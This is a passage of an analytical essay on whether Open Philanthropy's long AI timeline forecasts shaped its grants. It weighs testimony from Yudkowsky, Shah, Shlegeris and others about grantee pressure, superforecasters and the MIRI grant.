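On the Effective Altruism Forum, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report. He said close advisers to its staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years. He also described a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017, which began when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AI might be only five years away.

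Toby Ord kept the results of a 2017 exercise in which well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve without seeing the others'. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of the group was 2034, only 17 years away, so Yudkowsky's description of Oxford is wrong at least for these people. But Karnofsky, not this group, controlled Open Philanthropy's AI budget, and his median was 2060.

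### What Open Philanthropy promoted

Yudkowsky's second test is about publicity. Shah didn't think Open Philanthropy had set out to promote a 30-year median. He said it published research to improve the public discussion, and that Cotra's was the only one of its timelines reports to give that figure. Davidson's report on semi-informative priors implied a much later date, and his takeoff model implied an earlier one.

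The takeoff model came out about two months after ChatGPT, too late for Yudkowsky's test. But someone heavily involved in engineering it said that Davidson had the basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021 at the latest, and that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT. Shah added that a badly run organisation could hardly have noticed the change in public mood, rethought its strategy and prepared a long report in two months. This is good evidence that staff were developing a case for earlier dates before ChatGPT, but not that the case affected funding.

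Another participant recalled that at a confidential talk in 2018, about two people close to Open Philanthropy said they took short timelines seriously but didn't want this repeated. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. If that concern was widespread, people near the organisation may have had shorter timelines than published forecasts suggest. Open Philanthropy's circle would also have withheld the opinions Yudkowsky wanted it to promote.

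Participants also disagreed about the effect of publishing Cotra's report. Yudkowsky said he would probably not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled it obviously wrong but possibly something to build on. Kokotajlo had built on it by replacing the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet, which gave him a median of around 2030. He thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. Yudkowsky answered that if the same method can produce either 2030 or 2050, people are choosing inputs to fit what they already believe. Kokotajlo agreed that this is a general tendency. Still, his example shows that a reader could take the report seriously and come away expecting AI much sooner.

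### Pressure on grantees

Even if a funder never uses a forecast to choose grants, people who want its money may adopt its beliefs. Yudkowsky thinks this happened because Open Philanthropy picked people whose views it found acceptable, and because researchers knew without being told what would please it. He said that a funder who thinks AI is far off and that humanity will probably survive it, but pays for papers just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good. Shlegeris called this a poor description of the staff's attitudes at the time.

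According to Shah, Open Philanthropy worried that grantees would adjust their views to match its own. While he was at CHAI, he asked a visitor from the organisation for an opinion, and the visitor declined to give one for this reason. Shah found this frustrating and argued that CHAI's researchers were too opinionated to be swayed, but he conceded that grantees may have conformed anyway.

His account seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's memory of staff telling MIRI which premises to address, but both could be accurate, since different employees may have handled the matter differently. Staying silent would also have been less effective once the reports were public, because after 2020 an applicant could read Cotra's draft to learn what a prominent Open Philanthropy researcher thought about timelines.

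Yudkowsky cited superforecasters as a case of experts telling a funder what it wanted to hear. He claimed that a group of them had given AI only a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A reader corrected the figure to at least 5%, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, and pointed out that the superforecasters had been far more sceptical about AI than Open Philanthropy's staff. The superforecasters expected the largest AI training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, whereas Cotra had publicly predicted $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters trying to match Open Philanthropy's opinions would have predicted much faster progress.

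Open Philanthropy hadn't funded that tournament, so the participants had less reason to please it. But Steinhardt said Open Philanthropy had paid for a forecasting project of his, run through the company Hypermind, and progress surprised those forecasters as well.

Yudkowsky suggested that forecasters might have sensed that Open Philanthropy secretly wanted criticism from the more sceptical side. He said the winners of its 2023 essay contest had all argued for later dates or lower risk. His critic replied that a funder could just as easily want forecasters with more extreme views, to make its own look moderate. The forecasts give little support to a theory that could explain errors in either direction, and Yudkowsky agreed to revise his view somewhat. The contest is better evidence of what its judges considered a good challenge, but it took place after ChatGPT's release.

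People can also defer to a funder for reasons other than its money. Shah saw a lot of deference to Open Philanthropy in some communities and attributed it mainly to the staff's reputation as good thinkers. He compared it to the rationalist community's deference to Yudkowsky, and thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred. Owen Cotton-Barratt, also commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, saw the reports as earnest attempts to set out reasoning so that others could challenge it. He admitted that it was somewhat "confounding" for a large funder to employ the people writing them, but considered this a minor problem compared with the benefit of a more detailed discussion.

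Yudkowsky complained that it is hard to form beliefs about AI that aren't influenced by what funders and friends like to hear, and that Open Philanthropy hadn't treated this as a serious problem. He didn't dispute that the researchers were earnest. Karnofsky had at least looked for sceptics in 2016. That search could expose him to people who thought AI was further away, but it was less likely to correct a shared tendency to overestimate how long AI would take.

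### The grant to MIRI

MIRI should be the best test of the charge, because its leaders held the views that Yudkowsky says Open Philanthropy shut out. According to a participant in the exchange, Open Philanthropy wrote in its published explanation of an early grant to MIRI that it had considered amounts from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chosen the lowest because of the signal it would send. The participant had heard a rumour that Open Philanthropy's staff made this choice because academics they interviewed about funding AI research had dismissed MIRI as cranks, and the staff feared that association with it would damage their own credibility.

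Shlegeris said getting more people to take MIRI seriously had not been one of the organisation's core objectives. He also pointed out that a funder might want a group to have more influence without wanting to be seen as its backer. In that case, outsiders can learn something from a small grant about the funder's public position, but less about what its staff privately think of the work.

If the summary is accurate, a concern about appearances cost MIRI up to $1 million. That supports Yudkowsky's broader complaint that respectability affected funding. It gives little support to the claim that long timelines or low risk estimates determined the funding, because a funder that fully shared MIRI's forecasts could have had the same worry about its reputation. The concern also didn't keep MIRI's funding down for long, since Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million in October 2017. Cotra's and Carlsmith's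 reports can't have influenced either decision, because they came out years later. The advice Yudkowsky remembers about addressing the reports' premises could only have affected later applications.

### How much the testimony can settle

None of the main witnesses was neutral. Open Philanthropy had funded Shah's centre and Shlegeris's organisation, Karnofsky was defending his own decisions, and Yudkowsky's institute had wanted more money than it got. Most also gave their accounts several years after the conversations and attitudes they described, when events had made long timelines look less plausible.

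| Claim | Current evidence | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff told MIRI that its applications should address the reports' premises | Yudkowsky's memory | Letters to MIRI and notes on its applications |
| Karnofsky's median was about 2060 | Probabilities he published in 2021 | None needed |
| He planned for AI arriving in ten, five and three years | His memory | Planning papers from 2016 to 2022 |
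| Most AI safety money was aimed at earlier, riskier scenarios | Shlegeris's impression, partly supported by Karnofsky's 2016 post | Grantmakers' internal case for each large grant |
| Staff kept their opinions from grantees to avoid influencing them | Shah's memory of one conversation | Written guidance for staff |
| Concern about signalling reduced a grant to MIRI | A participant's summary of the published explanation | The full explanation and internal discussion of the amount |

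The documents support Yudkowsky on the median date but count against him on risk, at least for Karnofsky by August 2022. The claims about how these beliefs affected grants depend much more on memory. Shlegeris's claim is the most important and one of the hardest to check from outside, because many grants would help whether AI came early or late. CSET, for example, could advise governments in either case, so two people could disagree about which scenario its $55 million grant was "aimed at".

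Planning papers that assumed a three-year or five-year timeline would support Karnofsky's account, especially if they led to particular grants. Budget discussions and rejected applications would be the most useful records for finding out whether long timelines kept total funding down. A rejection would show a long timeline directly stopping a grant only if staff turned the project down because its benefits would come too soon to matter on their forecast. They might instead have doubted the applicant, feared for their reputation or had no time to investigate.
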